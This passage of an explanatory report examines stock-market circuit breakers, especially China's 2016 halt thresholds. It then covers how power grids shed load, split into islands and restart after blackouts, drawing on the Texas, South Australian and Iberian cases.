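China's two thresholds were unusually close together. After a 5% fall, the index had to lose only another 2.1% of its remaining value to reach the 7% threshold. In the United States, a market that has fallen 7% has to lose another 6.5% to reach the next threshold, at 13%, which triggers only another 15-minute halt. In Reuters' *China Suspends Market Circuit Breaker After Stock Rout* (2016), analysts and investors said the Chinese thresholds were too low and too close together.

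On 7 January the gap was even smaller because some trades went through while the exchanges were calculating the index and stopping trading. Tang (2016) reported that the index was down 5.38% when the first halt took effect, so when trading resumed, a further fall of 1.7% would close the market for the day.

Being locked in costs a fund more when a halt is longer. If a 15-minute halt would cost the fund 0.5% and selling immediately would cost 1%, the fund should wait even if the halt is certain. A closure for the rest of the day would cost much more, so the fund has a reason to sell first. In the model by Chen, Petukhov and Wang, the increase in volatility is larger earlier in the session, when a closure would last longer. China's second closure came with almost the whole four-hour trading day still ahead.

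Chen recommends wider thresholds in markets where prices normally move more, so China's should have been wider than America's. He also advises regulators to look for direct signs of disorderly trading instead of relying on price alone. In March 2020 he saw no obvious signs of disorder as the American market approached its threshold, and he thinks the market would probably have been fine without the halts. *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers* suggests triggering halts by volatility instead of price, which in its model creates less extra volatility.

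Regulators also choose how much of the market to stop. When a halt covers only one share or one exchange, traders can go elsewhere, as they could during the flash crash. Cui and Gozluklu studied 54 single-stock halts in large American companies and found that trading and volatility rose in related shares that were still open. China's rule covered both shares and index futures, which removed the most obvious alternatives. But this also made a halt worse for anyone caught in it, which gave traders more reason to sell early.

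### Trading systems that learn the rule

One of the CSRC's aims was to reduce the volatility caused by automated trading. But a trading program can account for the halt rule more precisely than a person can. Because the thresholds are public, the program can continuously track how close the market is to a halt and compare the cost of selling with the cost of waiting.

A machine-learning system might sell in anticipation of a halt without anyone telling it to. Suppose a firm trains one by having it trade thousands of times in a simulated market and rewarding it for profit. If the simulation includes halts, and the system loses money when a halt keeps it from selling, it may learn to sell when the index is down 4%. The firm might not discover this until a real market falls that far.

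Such a system would have to learn mostly from simulations, because American market-wide halts occurred on only five days between 1988 and 2020. Those simulations may leave out the behaviour that matters most, which is traders hurrying to sell before a halt. *Comparing effects of price limit and circuit breaker in stock exchanges* (2023) used an agent-based model, which simulates a market of many artificial traders. It found that price limits and halts were about equally good at preventing falls when they had the same settings, but it did not examine selling in anticipation of a halt. A system trained in a market like that would have no experience of such selling, and it could badly underestimate how fast prices might fall the last 1% before the threshold.

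The similarity of the systems also matters. The five funds in the table sell one after another, which gives buyers time to step in. If all five used the same model and sold when the chance of a halt reached 25%, a rise from 24% to 26% would make them all sell at once, and the chance would jump straight to 66%.

Learning could instead make systems less likely to sell near a threshold. Prices reversed after more than three-quarters of the single-stock pauses in Moise's study, so a system trained on those episodes might learn to buy when others are rushing to sell. That would help in a brief panic, but in March 2020 buying this way would have lost money on the three days when the market closed below the level that had triggered the halt.

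Existing market data can't show which of these is more likely. Programs already did much of the trading in the years that Chen and his co-authors studied, but total volume and volatility don't show whether programs or people sold first. Subrahmanyam cites research showing that shares on the New York Stock Exchange became easier to trade as algorithmic trading increased, but that research covers ordinary trading, when no halt was expected. Exchanges could test the question more directly by asking firms to run their systems through the same simulated fall with and without the halt rule, then comparing how much they sell.

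## How a grid is split into islands and restarted from nothing

A trading halt gives people 15 minutes to decide what to do. A power grid that loses a large generator may have only seconds, so automatic equipment has to act before the control room can.

Grids have traditionally relied on synchronous generators, heavy machines that spin in step with one another and set the frequency of the current. The frequency is 50 cycles a second (50 hertz, or Hz) in Europe and Australia and 60 Hz in North America. The wires store almost no energy, so when power runs short, the missing power has to come from the motion of the machines. They slow down, and the frequency falls. A surplus speeds them up and raises the frequency. The heavier and faster the machines, the more slowly the frequency changes, a property engineers call inertia.

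A governor on each generator corrects small dips in frequency by letting more water, steam or gas into the turbine. For larger shortages, grids rely on load shedding, which means disconnecting some customers so the rest keep their supply. Relays do this automatically when the frequency falls to set levels, and operators can also order it. Other relays disconnect the generators to protect them, but load shedding has to happen first because every generator that disconnects makes the shortage worse.

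During a severe freeze in February 2021, power stations failed across Texas, and relays nearly disconnected more generators before automatic load shedding began. According to the official inquiry, FERC and NERC's *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages in Texas* (2021), the frequency stayed below 59.4 Hz for about four and a half minutes in the early hours of 15 February. Relays could disconnect generators after nine minutes below that level, but automatic load shedding did not begin until 59.3 Hz. The frequency was between the two thresholds, so operators had to shed load by hand. If it had stayed below 59.4 Hz for another four and a half minutes, Texas could have lost about 17,000 megawatts (MW) of generation and perhaps the whole grid.

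Operators in Texas and neighbouring states cut 23,418 MW of demand during the freeze, the largest controlled load shedding in American history. This saved the grid, but more than 4.5 million people in Texas lost power, some for as long as four days. Fallen power lines caused some of these outages. At least 210 people died, most of them from causes connected to the loss of power.

Some of the load shedding also cut power to natural gas facilities that fueled power stations, which reduced generation as well as demand. FERC and NERC recommended exempting the facilities that power stations depend on, but warned against exempting too many, because each exempt circuit shifts more of the cuts to other customers.

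### Islands that survive and islands that collapse

Shedding load may not be enough if a disturbance is spreading along the lines between regions. Relays can then disconnect those lines and leave each side to balance itself.

On 24 July 2021, the Iberian Peninsula separated from the rest of the continental European grid for about an hour, and some customers lost power. The automatic defences worked and the split did no major damage to the power system, according to *Final report on the power system separation of Iberia from Continental Europe* (2022), a notice by ACER, the European Union's agency for energy regulators. The investigators blamed poor communication between the emergency services and the grid operator, and found no fault in how the grid was operated or planned.

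They were more worried about small generators on local networks, some of which disconnected during the disturbance. These generators make load shedding less effective even if they keep running. Suppose a district uses 30 MW and its solar panels supply 12 MW. Disconnecting the district relieves the grid of only 18 MW, because it also disconnects the panels.

The 2021 island survived, but the island that formed in South Australia on 28 September 2016 collapsed almost at once. Tornadoes damaged three transmission lines that afternoon, and the resulting faults caused six voltage dips within two minutes. Most of the affected wind farms had a setting that cut their output after a fixed number of dips. Nine wind farms reduced their combined output by 456 MW in less than seven seconds. The Australian Energy Market Operator, which ran the grid, did not know about the setting, according to its report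 *Black System South Australia 28 September 2016* (2017).

More power then flowed in from neighbouring Victoria over the Heywood Interconnector. The generators on either side began to fall out of step, and a relay disconnected the link, as designed. South Australia was now an island with 1,826 MW of demand and a shortage of 966 MW.

The frequency fell by about 6 Hz per second. At that rate it takes half a second to drop from 50 Hz to 47 Hz, below which generators no longer have to stay connected. The load-shedding relays could keep up only with falls of up to about 3 Hz per second. In earlier separations the frequency had fallen more slowly than that, but this time fewer conventional generators were running, so the grid had less inertia. About 850,000 customers lost power.

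Faster relays might not have saved the island. AEMO calculated that even if load shedding had removed 60% of demand, the remaining load of roughly 800 MW might still have been too much for the generators. Cutting so much demand at once can also raise the voltage enough to make generators disconnect. In an island with few synchronous generators, more than 10% of the relays protecting transmission lines could fail to act or act when they should not.

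The operator therefore tried to make a future island easier to save. It limited imports over Heywood so that losing the link alone would not make the frequency fall faster than 3 Hz per second, and it required a minimum number of synchronous generators to run. These rules limit the use of the cheapest mix of power on ordinary days, but they improve the island's chance of surviving a severe failure.

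### The order of a black start

If the whole grid goes dead, operators first look for a neighbouring grid that still has power. The National Academies note that one is almost always available and that restoration usually works best from the edges of the blacked-out area. Operators need a black start when no neighbour can help, or when they want a second source in case the first attempt fails.

Before sending power anywhere, grid operators check for damage and open breakers to divide the dead grid into small sections. Otherwise, the first generator to start could be connected to an entire city's load.

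Most large power stations cannot start without outside electricity for their pumps, fans and controls. A hydroelectric unit needs much less, so a battery or small diesel generator can power its controls and open the gates that let water into the turbine. Once the unit is running, operators close breakers one at a time to energise a path to a larger power station.

The path can cause trouble before it reaches any customers. A long, lightly loaded line tends to raise the voltage, and a transformer can draw a large surge of current when switched on. Generators may also need some demand to run steadily. Operators therefore connect small blocks of customers along the way, mainly to stabilise the generator rather than to restore service.

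The larger power stations come next. Nuclear plants get priority because they need outside power for a safe shutdown. The National Academies also give high priority to the pumping stations that keep gas pipelines under pressure. As more generators start, operators build one or more stable islands and supply hospitals and other important customers within them.

To join two islands, operators match their voltages and frequencies and close the connecting breaker when the two are in step. If one island runs at 50 Hz and the other at 49.9 Hz, they come into step once every 10 seconds and stay within 10 degrees of alignment for only about half a second. Closing the breaker at the wrong moment can send a damaging surge through the generators. The combined island has more inertia and can take on larger blocks of customers. Operators repeat the process until the islands form one grid again.

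### How much demand a small island can take

A block of customers that a national grid would barely notice can upset an island with one generator. The frequency initially falls at this rate:

rate of fall = demand added × normal frequency ÷ (2 × inertia constant × generator rating)

The inertia constant is the number of seconds for which the generator could supply its full rated power from its motion alone. Take a 100 MVA hydro unit with an inertia constant of 3 seconds on a 50 Hz system. (MVA, or megavolt-amperes, measures electrical capacity, and here 100 MVA can stand for roughly 100 MW.) When the unit picks up 5 MW of demand, the frequency begins to fall at

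5 × 50 ÷ (2 × 3 × 100) ≈ 0.42 Hz per second

The governor then lets in more water. Its droop setting determines how far the frequency falls as the generator takes on load. With 5% droop, going from no load to full load lowers the frequency by 5%, or 2.5 Hz. The 5 MW block is one-twentieth of full load, so the frequency settles at 49.875 Hz if it started at 50. It first dips lower because the extra water takes time to arrive. Operators then raise the unit's output to bring the frequency back to 50 Hz before connecting the next block.

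A 20 MW block would make the frequency fall four times as fast, at about 1.67 Hz per second, and settle 0.5 Hz below normal. That could trigger the island's load-shedding relays, or shut down the generator and black out the island again. A second identical generator would halve both the rate of fall and the final drop.

The size of a block of load is hard to predict after a long blackout. Normally, thermostats switch heaters, refrigerators and air conditioners on and off at different times. After several hours without power, nearly every room is too cold or too hot, so most of the appliances switch on together, which engineers call cold load pickup.

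Suppose a district has 6,000 heaters of 2 kW each. On an ordinary evening, 40% of them are running and draw 4.8 MW. When power returns after a long outage, all 6,000 may start at once and draw 12 MW. An operator who expected about 5 MW would see the hydro unit's frequency fall at 1 Hz per second instead of 0.42, and settle 0.3 Hz low. As the homes warm up, demand falls again and the operator has to reduce generation.

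Rooftop solar causes the opposite problem. Ordinary solar panels shut down in a blackout and reconnect automatically some minutes after the supply returns. If a 5 MW block has panels that can produce 4 MW, the operator connects 5 MW of demand and soon afterwards sees only 1 MW. That may be too little for the generator to run steadily. If the frequency moves too far, the panels may all disconnect at once, and the generator must suddenly supply the other 4 MW. On a sunny day, a district with more panels could send power back into an island with too little demand to absorb it.

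Australia, where rooftop solar is common, now treats steady demand as a service worth buying for grid restarts. In its advice on restart rules, the grid operator, AEMO (2025), said stable islands need frequency and voltage control, stable load and flexible generators, as well as units that can start themselves. AEMC, which makes Australia's electricity market rules, revised the national standard in its *System Restart Review* (2025) to give AEMO the flexibility to buy these supporting services. AEMO says it also plans to test automatic control of rooftop solar during a restart.

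### Restart units that failed in South Australia

In 2016, the operator had contracts with two power stations, Quarantine and Mintaro, to help restart South Australia's grid. Both failed.

The grid collapsed at 4:18 pm Australian Eastern Standard Time. By 4:30 the operator and ElectraNet, which owned the transmission lines, had agreed to try two ways of restoring power at once. The Quarantine power station would supply power to the larger stations around Torrens Island, while other staff built a path from Victoria through Heywood.

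At Quarantine, a small generator had to start a larger one. The small generator started, but when ElectraNet connected it to the large generator's transformers at full voltage, the transformers drew a surge of current and a breaker opened. After three attempts to close the breaker, the stored energy that operated it ran out. A crew had to reset it on site, which did not happen until the next morning.

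Quarantine had passed its tests with a slightly different switching sequence. In the tests, staff connected the two generators before starting the small one, so the voltage rose gradually without a surge. ElectraNet had written separate procedures for a test and for a real blackout because it protected a customer's equipment differently in each. The operator had copies of both, but AEMO found that none of its staff or the power station's staff involved in the tests had noticed the difference.

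The failure delayed the restart of the Torrens Island generators by about an hour. Quarantine's owner offered to try several of its small generators together, but nobody had tested that arrangement and the operator judged the risks unknown.

At Mintaro, the emergency diesel generator ran for five seconds before an electrical fault destroyed part of its windings. Lightning struck very close to the station at about that time and probably caused the fault. Mintaro's failure did not by itself delay the restart, because its main unit alone was too small and too far away to start the large generators at Torrens Island.

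The storm that blacked out the state probably also disabled the less important of its two restart units. The other unit, Quarantine, would probably have failed in calm weather too if operators had used the same switching sequence.

The town of Port Lincoln is a clearer case of the same storm disabling both the main supply and the backup. Its three local generators had passed a test the day before the storm. After the blackout they started as planned and ran the town as an island from 7:15 pm. At 12:53 am two of them shut down because of the extreme weather, and the third could not keep the frequency steady alone. The town lost power again, and operators could not reconnect it to the main grid until the evening of 30 September.

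Operators restored the rest of the state with power from Victoria. It reached Torrens Island through the interconnector at 6:28 pm, and the first customers had electricity by 7 pm. At 8:40 pm operators had to stop adding customers for about half an hour because the link was carrying 100 MW more than its limit. By midnight they had restored 80% to 90% of the demand that the damaged network could serve. Reconnecting the last customers, in the north, took until 11 October.

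AEMO compared South Australia's recovery with those from other large blackouts. Turkey restored 80% of demand in 6.5 hours in 2015, while Hawaii took 15 hours to reach the same share in 2008. South Australia's recovery compares reasonably well, but it depended on a neighbouring grid that still had power. Without one, the state would have had to wait for someone to reset Quarantine's breaker or risk using the untested arrangement.

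The operator recommended that tests copy a real restart as closely as possible, but tests usually cover only part of one. AusNet, which runs Victoria's transmission network, distinguishes local tests, which check whether a unit can energise equipment at its own site, from deeper tests that involve more of the network. A deeper test takes more effort and may disturb customers, but a test that skipped the real procedure could not find Quarantine's fault, which lay in the switching between generators.

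### Cold weather and the Texas restart units

Texas never had to attempt a black start in February 2021, but it might have struggled. It had 28 black-start units, including alternates. At about 1:45 am on 15 February, when the danger of a total blackout was greatest, four of them were out of service and two could produce only part of their normal output. Together, these six units had lost about 242 MW, or 14% of the state's black-start capacity.

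That figure describes one moment. Over the whole freeze, 82% of the units had an outage, a reduction in output or a failure to start at some point. They did not all fail at once, so Texas would not necessarily have been left with only 18% of them. But FERC and NERC linked problems at 46% of the units to frozen equipment or limited fuel, which were also major causes of the power shortage.

All 28 units used natural gas as their main fuel, although some could also burn another fuel. After a blackout, the equipment that delivers the gas may need electricity. A unit with fuel stored on site avoids this problem, as long as the fuel has not run out and the unit's operators have recently practised switching to it.

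Texas also lacked the kind of alternating-current link to a neighbour that South Australia used to restart its grid. Its only links to neighbouring grids are direct-current ones, with a total capacity of about 1,220 MW. South Australia also had a direct-current link to Victoria, but it needed a live supply at both ends and could not help to start a dead grid. The inquiry said Texas could not rely on imports to restore its system and asked the grid operator to study new connections.

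A follow-up study, FERC and NERC's *Blackstart and Next-Start Resource Availability in the Texas Interconnection* (2023), examined the restart units in more detail. When FERC presented the results, it called for the gas and electricity industries to plan a restart together. Utility Dive reported that the study also advised planners to check each unit for single points of failure and to consider the variety of fuels across the fleet. The 28 units offer less protection if one frozen pipeline can stop several of them.

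After a severe winter storm in December 2022, investigators recommended a similar study of cold-weather readiness outside Texas, as Peters explained to western grid operators in *Blackstart Resource Availability and Readiness in the Eastern and Western Interconnections recommendations* (2025). NERC's *Blackstart Resource Availability and Readiness in the Eastern and Western Interconnections* followed in November 2025.

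### Starting a grid from batteries

As gas and coal stations close, grids will have fewer conventional units to start from. Batteries could replace some of them. A battery needs no fuel delivery or warm-up, but it connects to the grid through an inverter, which turns direct current into alternating current. Most inverters can only follow an existing voltage, so they don't work on a dead grid. A grid-forming inverter sets its own voltage and frequency, as NESO's *Great Britain's First Grid Forming Battery Connects in Scotland* explains.

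The most detailed public trial took place in June 2023 at Redhouse, a substation in central Scotland. Engineers used an 8 MW grid-forming battery to energise local lines and transformers, then a much larger transformer and 10.6 kilometres of 132,000-volt transmission line. They added a solar farm to the island and synchronised the island with the main grid. A prototype controller automated much of the work, according to Distributed ReStart's *Demonstration of Black Start from DERs (Live Trials Report)* (2023).

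The battery picked up 4 MW of demand, half its power rating, in a single step, and might have managed more if the test equipment had been able to apply it. If the hydro unit in the earlier example picked up half its rating at once, its frequency would start to fall at more than 4 Hz per second. A battery has no heavy rotor to slow down, and its electronics can adjust output almost immediately.

Energising equipment was less reliable. In several attempts, protection systems disconnected the battery or the line as engineers tried to energise transformers. In another, the battery and a diesel generator became unstable together, the voltage sank repeatedly and the generator shut down. Engineers had more success with a relay that closed the breaker at a chosen point in the voltage cycle to reduce the surge of current. The same kind of surge had caused the attempt at Quarantine to fail, so engineers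 still need to rehearse the exact switching sequence when they use batteries.

The Redhouse test was also easier than a real blackout in some ways. An adjustable bank of electrical loads stood in for customers, so there was no surge from many heaters switching on at once. A separate diesel generator powered the battery site's supporting equipment. The battery held at most 8 megawatt-hours, enough to supply 4 megawatts for two hours. A battery that had sold most of its energy before the blackout would have much less, so a grid operator that relies on a battery has to pay its owner to keep some energy in reserve.

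Earlier trials in the same project started islands from hydro and biomass generators and connected wind farms to one of them. The project team hoped that such islands would help Britain meet its target, which applies from 2026, of restoring 60% of demand within 24 hours of a total shutdown. South Australia restored power faster than that, but Britain's target covers a whole country with no guarantee of outside help.

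Batteries can also start conventional power stations. A Californian utility used one to start a gas turbine, according to Energy-Storage.news' *National Grid wants UK storage to provide black start next year*. In simulations described by CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, grid-forming batteries performed better in a black start than synchronous generators. The batteries' main weakness was a limited supply of reactive power, which supports the voltage on long lines and in transformers.

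In May 2026 the manufacturer Sungrow said its battery system had established a stable voltage within 19 seconds in a black-start test, Energy-Storage.news reported. Sungrow ran the test at its own site, so recent claims like this one need independent checks. The larger question is whether batteries can keep a city-sized island running. AEMO has planned a trial of an island larger than 100 MW with no synchronous generators, which it describes as a world first.

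## The Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025

At 12:33 pm Spanish time on 28 April 2025, the power grids of mainland Spain and Portugal collapsed together. More than 50 million people lost power in Europe's most severe blackout in over 20 years. Operators had to restart both grids at once, using black starts and help from neighbouring countries.

ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's transmission grid operators, set up a panel of 49 experts to investigate. Its two leaders came from grid companies in Austria and Hungary, which the blackout did not affect. The panel looked for technical causes and left legal blame to national authorities. *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (ENTSO-E, 2026) summarises its final report, published in March 2026. According to *Without blaming anyone for the blackout, experts recommend improving monitoring* (ECO News, 2026), the panel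 could not explain why some Spanish generators had disconnected, because their owners said they had no fault records.

### How rising voltage brought down the grid

In the South Australian blackout and the Texas emergency, a shortage of generation made the frequency fall. The Iberian collapse began instead with high voltage. Voltage depends on reactive power, which is energy that flows back and forth between the grid and its equipment without doing useful work. Motors and coils absorb reactive power, which lowers the voltage. A power line can absorb or produce it, and one that carries little current produces more than it absorbs, which raises the voltage. Bialek (2026) explains in *The 2025 Iberian Blackout* that reactive power cannot travel far, so operators have to balance it region by region.

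In the half hour before the collapse, the frequency and the flow of power in Iberia twice swung back and forth. Spanish and French operators followed an agreed procedure for damping such oscillations. They reduced Spain's exports to France and reconnected about ten idle transmission lines, so each line carried less power. The oscillations died down, but the lightly loaded lines raised the voltage, which was still within the permitted range at 12:32 pm.

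Over the next 48 seconds, large wind and solar plants reduced their output by about 500 MW. Under Spanish rules, these plants absorbed reactive power in fixed proportion to their output. For example, a solar plant producing 100 MW might absorb 20 Mvar (megavars, the unit of reactive power). If it cut its output to 50 MW, it would absorb only 10 Mvar, and the other 10 Mvar would stay on the grid and raise the voltage. A plant that could respond to voltage would have absorbed more as the voltage rose.

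At 12:32:57 a transformer near Granada disconnected because of high voltage, and the grid lost 355 MW of generation. Plants near Badajoz producing 727 MW disconnected at 12:33:16, and plants in five provinces producing another 928 MW followed within two seconds. The plants that disconnected also stopped absorbing reactive power, so the voltage rose again and more plants disconnected. In about 80 seconds Spain lost more than 2,500 MW.

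By 12:33:19 the Iberian generators were falling out of step with the rest of Europe. Relays disconnected the alternating-current lines to France two seconds later, which kept the collapse from spreading. By 12:33:24 the peninsula's grid had lost power.

Automatic load shedding began in both countries during those last seconds and worked as designed, as the peninsula's automatic defences had in July 2021, when the peninsula survived as an island. But load shedding is meant to correct a shortage of generation. It also raises the voltage, because disconnecting customers removes motors that absorb reactive power and lightens the load on the lines. Bialek writes that load shedding made the overvoltage worse, although investigators found that blocking it would not have prevented the blackout.

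More inertia would not have prevented the Iberian blackout, though it might have slowed South Australia's collapse in 2016. *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026), from the British energy research centre UKERC, quotes the panel's conclusion that the peninsula would have lost synchronism even with much higher inertia.

Spain also allowed its 400-kilovolt (kV) grid to reach 435 kV, while the usual European limit is 420 kV. Generators had to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kV, depending on when they entered service, so at the permitted maximum the grid was within 5 kV of a voltage at which power stations could disconnect.

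Some plants disconnected at even lower voltages because their protection settings did not meet the rules. *Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025* (Gouverneur, 2025) reports that the transformer near Granada disconnected when its grid side was at only 417.9 kV. The stricter European limit alone might not have prevented that first large loss.

### Reactors switched by hand

Spain could have lowered the voltage with more of its shunt reactors, which are large coils that absorb reactive power. Spanish operators connect and disconnect these coils manually. At 12:32 pm they had about 58% of the country's shunt reactor capacity connected, and they could not connect the rest in time.

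Operators had disconnected some of the reactors minutes earlier. The voltage had dipped during the oscillations, and disconnecting reactors was a sensible way to raise it. Afterwards they began reconnecting reactors, which helped steady the voltage until 12:32.

Suppose an operator takes two minutes to notice a rise in voltage, choose a reactor, check that it is safe to connect and send the command. If the operator had started at 12:32:00, when the final rise began, the reactor would have connected at 12:34:00, 36 seconds after the grid lost power. An operator who needed only 50 seconds could have connected one reactor before the Granada transformer disconnected. But at 12:32:00 the voltage was still within limits, so the operator would have had little reason to hurry.

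An automatic controller could measure the voltage at the reactor's own substation and connect the reactor within seconds. Bialek notes that about half of France's reactors can connect automatically when the voltage rises quickly. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* reports that, in the panel's simulations, larger reserves of reactive power could have prevented the cascade. This supports automatic switching, but it doesn't prove that the idle reactors would have been enough. They would also have had to be near where the voltage was rising.

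Engineers would have to choose the controller's delay and voltage threshold carefully. One of the oscillations that day had a period of five seconds, so a controller that reacted instantly might have repeatedly connected and disconnected the same reactor. A controller that acted only after the voltage had stayed high for five seconds would not respond to the swings and would still react much faster than a person. With a threshold of 420 kV, a controller near Granada would have done nothing before the transformer disconnected at 417.9 kV.

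People had more time to prevent the blackout earlier in the day. The voltage had begun to vary noticeably by 10:30 am. Ten conventional power stations were controlling it, fewer than usual, because a unit in Andalusia was out of service. That morning Red Eléctrica, the Spanish grid operator, decided it did not need to replace the unit for the rest of the day. It later told another power station to connect, but the grid collapsed before the station could do so. Some conventional generators also absorbed less reactive power than the rules required. Automatic reactors would have helped in the last 80 seconds, but with more voltage control that morning, Spain might not have needed them.

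### Restarting Spain and Portugal

Relays disconnected Iberia from France and kept the French grid running, so Spain had a source of power for its restart. Restoration began at 12:44 pm, 11 minutes after the collapse, according to Balkan Green Energy News' *Blackout in Spain, Portugal started with 2,200 MW power production loss*. The encyclopedia article *2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout* lists the reconnection of a first line from France at that time, the link to Morocco at 1:04 pm and a second French line at 1:35 pm.

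Spanish operators extended live lines inward from the borders while hydroelectric stations inside the country attempted black starts. Operators built islands around the stations that succeeded and gradually added gas-fired power stations and customers. By 3:30 pm Spain had eight such islands, Power Peak Digest reported.

Black starts, which restart a region's grid from its own power plants, failed in Galicia, eastern Asturias, Cantabria, the eastern coastal region of Levante, Toledo and Andalusia, according to Power Magazine. These failures delayed recovery but did not prevent it, because operators could re-energise the regions from neighbouring zones that already had power.

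Portugal depended more on its own power stations at first, because its only connections to other grids run through Spain. It had black-start contracts with two stations, Castelo de Bode (hydroelectric) and Tapada do Outeiro (gas). Some starts failed, and operators had to rebuild some islands, according to the news agency Lusa (2025). According to the encyclopedia timeline, the first successful start came at 4:11 pm, more than three and a half hours after the blackout began, and the second at 5:26 pm.

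The Portuguese islands then grew slowly. Operators initially added demand in steps of about 5 MW, according to *The Iberian Peninsula Power Grid Blackout* by INESC TEC, a Portuguese research institute. Digital Substation reported that the blackout had cut off 5,900 MW of demand in Portugal, which would have taken 1,180 steps of that size to restore. Operators can add demand in larger steps as an island grows, but Portugal also needed outside help.

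At 6:36 pm Spanish time, operators energised a line from Spain, and Portugal again received power at the continental grid's frequency. By 10 pm in Portugal, or 11 pm in Spain, the grid operator REN had powered 85 of its 89 substations and switching stations, according to its *Only 4 substations to be connected at 10:00 p.m* (2025). Portugal's transmission grid was fully working at 12:22 am and Spain's at about 4 am. By 7 am Spain had restored 99.95% of demand, according to Red Eléctrica (2025).

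Klaus Kaschnitz, one of the panel's leaders, called the recovery "quite rapid". But Spain had help from two countries that still had power, and Portugal later had help from Spain, so these recovery times don't indicate how long a restart would take without such help.

Some substations were also without outside power for more than 15 hours. A substation with no local generator and an eight-hour battery, the usual minimum in FERC's study, would have run out of backup power long before electricity returned to the last parts of the Spanish grid.

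### What slowed the restart

The grid operators' voice systems kept working, but those of distribution companies and power stations failed. A restart depends on all three being able to talk to each other, because a distributor needs to warn the control room before connecting customers, and the power station has to be ready for the extra load.

Some black-start units had difficulty starting, which also delayed the larger power stations that were waiting for them to supply power. The panel recommended realistic tests of black starts and island operation, including different generator settings and the kinds of demand a unit would meet in a real restart. Such tests are more likely to find faults like the one in the switching sequence at Quarantine power station in South Australia.

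Solar power made the islands harder to keep stable. The blackout began around midday in mostly sunny weather, so solar panels that reconnected on their own could cancel out much of the demand that operators had just added. Most solar systems smaller than 1 MW, many of them on rooftops, sent no readings to the control rooms and could not receive commands. Operators therefore could not see how much solar power was about to return and could not delay it. The expert panel warned that energising lines with many solar panels too early could make an island collapse, and called for clear rules on when solar panels may reconnect.

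The restoration plans also did not fit the scale of the blackout, because they assumed a local failure with power still available nearby. Operators had to repeat switching operations many times, according to the *Summary Report on the Events and Actions of the NPPs* (2026) by CSN, Spain's nuclear safety regulator.

### Nuclear plants without outside power

Nuclear fuel keeps producing heat after a reactor shuts down, so the plant still needs electricity for cooling. When the blackout began, four of Spain's seven reactors were generating and three were already shut down. The four running reactors shut down automatically as the grid's frequency fell, and emergency diesel generators started at all five sites.

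One diesel generator at the Trillo plant failed to start, but another started automatically and supplied the same equipment. Trillo was refuelling at the time, and its rules required only two working backup generators. CSN found that essential safety equipment had power at every plant throughout the blackout.

Lasting outside power took between 5 and 15 hours to return. At three plants, power returned and then failed again. Trillo first received power from a nearby substation at 2:03 pm, lost it four times and did not have a steady supply until 8:28 pm. Almaraz received power from one hydroelectric station, lost it at 1:55 pm and later received it from another. A plant that stopped its diesel generators as soon as outside power returned would have had to start them again, so an operator has to wait until the grid is stable before stopping them.

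The plants had communication problems too. CSN's inspectors at Almaraz could not reach its emergency room by telephone until 9:35 pm, nine hours after the blackout began. Three plants had trouble finding relief staff, although every essential post remained filled. A restart that lasts into the night needs a second shift, which may be hard to bring in when telephones and trains are not working.

### Automation to prevent a collapse and people to recover from it

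The panel made 23 recommendations. Some call for faster automatic action before a collapse, while others prepare people to restart the grid after one.

| Recommendation | Problem on 28 April | Time available |
|---|---|---|
| Switch shunt reactors automatically | Operators could not connect idle reactors in time | About 80 seconds |
| Test black starts and island operation every three years | Some units had difficulty starting, and some islands failed | Hours |
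| Train grid operators, distributors and major grid users together at least every three years | Companies had to coordinate a restart larger than their plans assumed | Hours |
| Give grid operators and key power stations 24 hours of communications independent of public networks | Voice links failed at distributors and power stations | Up to 16 hours |

Connecting a reactor is a simple response to a local measurement, and on 28 April it had to happen faster than control room operators could manage. They had more time during the restart, but it required more judgement. When an island failed in Galicia, for example, operators had to decide which neighbouring zone could spare power and in what order to reconnect the lines. They also had to agree the plan with distributors and power stations, so the panel wanted these companies to hold joint exercises in tasks such as synchronising islands and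 deciding which power station controls the frequency.

The panel also called for regular joint drills of the defences that act before a blackout, such as load shedding. Automatic protection disconnected much of the generation that Spain lost, sometimes at voltages the plants should have withstood, so more automation will not prevent a similar collapse if its settings are wrong. The panel therefore asked grid operators to check protection settings and prepare their defence plans for rapid changes in voltage.

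The 24-hour requirement for communications would have covered the whole restart of 28 April, with about eight hours to spare. But 24 hours might not be enough after a storm that damages lines, as the one in South Australia did.

### What has changed since

The panel's recommendations are voluntary. Spain has made progress on voltage control. Its energy regulator, CNMC, changed the rules so that wind and solar plants could respond to the voltage. In March 2026 the first 50 plants, most of them solar, were providing this service with a capacity of 4.4 GW, according to infoLibre's *Las plantas fotovoltaicas comienzan ya a regular la tensión de la red*. By late October the total had reached 15 GW (Acosta, 2026, *Red Eléctrica habilita ya 15 GW de renovables para dar un empujón*), about 46% of the 32.5 GW that could take part.

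Red Eléctrica has also kept more gas and nuclear plants available since the blackout, partly to control the voltage. This is expensive. The cost of adjusting the power station schedule to keep the grid secure rose by 49% in 2025, to €3.77 billion, according to El Español's *Red Eléctrica y el blindaje para evitar apagones* (2026).

In May 2026 the Spanish government began consulting on a €607 million plan for the grid. The plan would replace four old shunt reactors and add 28 new ones, along with four e-STATCOMs, electronic devices that can absorb or supply reactive power automatically, according to Libertad Digital's *Red Eléctrica, que no asume culpas por el apagón, pide 607 millones* (2026). More reactors would give operators more capacity to lower the voltage. But if the voltage rose as fast as it did on 28 April, idle reactors would help only if they switched on automatically.

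The voltage limit is more contentious. Intereconomía's *Red Eléctrica, responsable de control de tensión, según la Aelec* (2025) reports that in November 2025 Red Eléctrica argued against lowering Spain's maximum from 435 to 420 kV, saying the change would greatly increase costs and that existing equipment could not guarantee the lower limit. Four months later the panel recommended that Spain apply the 420 kV limit. New equipment and voltage control by solar plants could make the limit easier to meet, but the cost is a real objection until Spain has enough of both.

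The companies still disagree about who was responsible. Red Eléctrica said it "did not fail" and that many of the recommendations were already in place or under way in Spain (Enlit, *Final ENTSO-E report sheds light on 'multiple factors' that caused Iberia blackout*, 2026). Aelec, which represents large electricity companies, blames Red Eléctrica for running too few conventional generators that day and for failing to act on earlier warnings (Bolsamania, *Las grandes eléctricas insisten en culpar a REE del apagón*, 2026). CNMC opened investigations into Red Eléctrica and the major power companies in April 2026, and Bialek wrote in August that the results were not yet known.

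Portugal's energy regulator ordered REN to contract two more black-start stations, at Baixo Sabor and Alqueva. AMAN Alliance reported that they were due to be ready on 1 January 2026 and would bring the total to four. This gives Portugal more chances to start an island if one station fails, but both new stations are hydroelectric and need enough water in their reservoirs.

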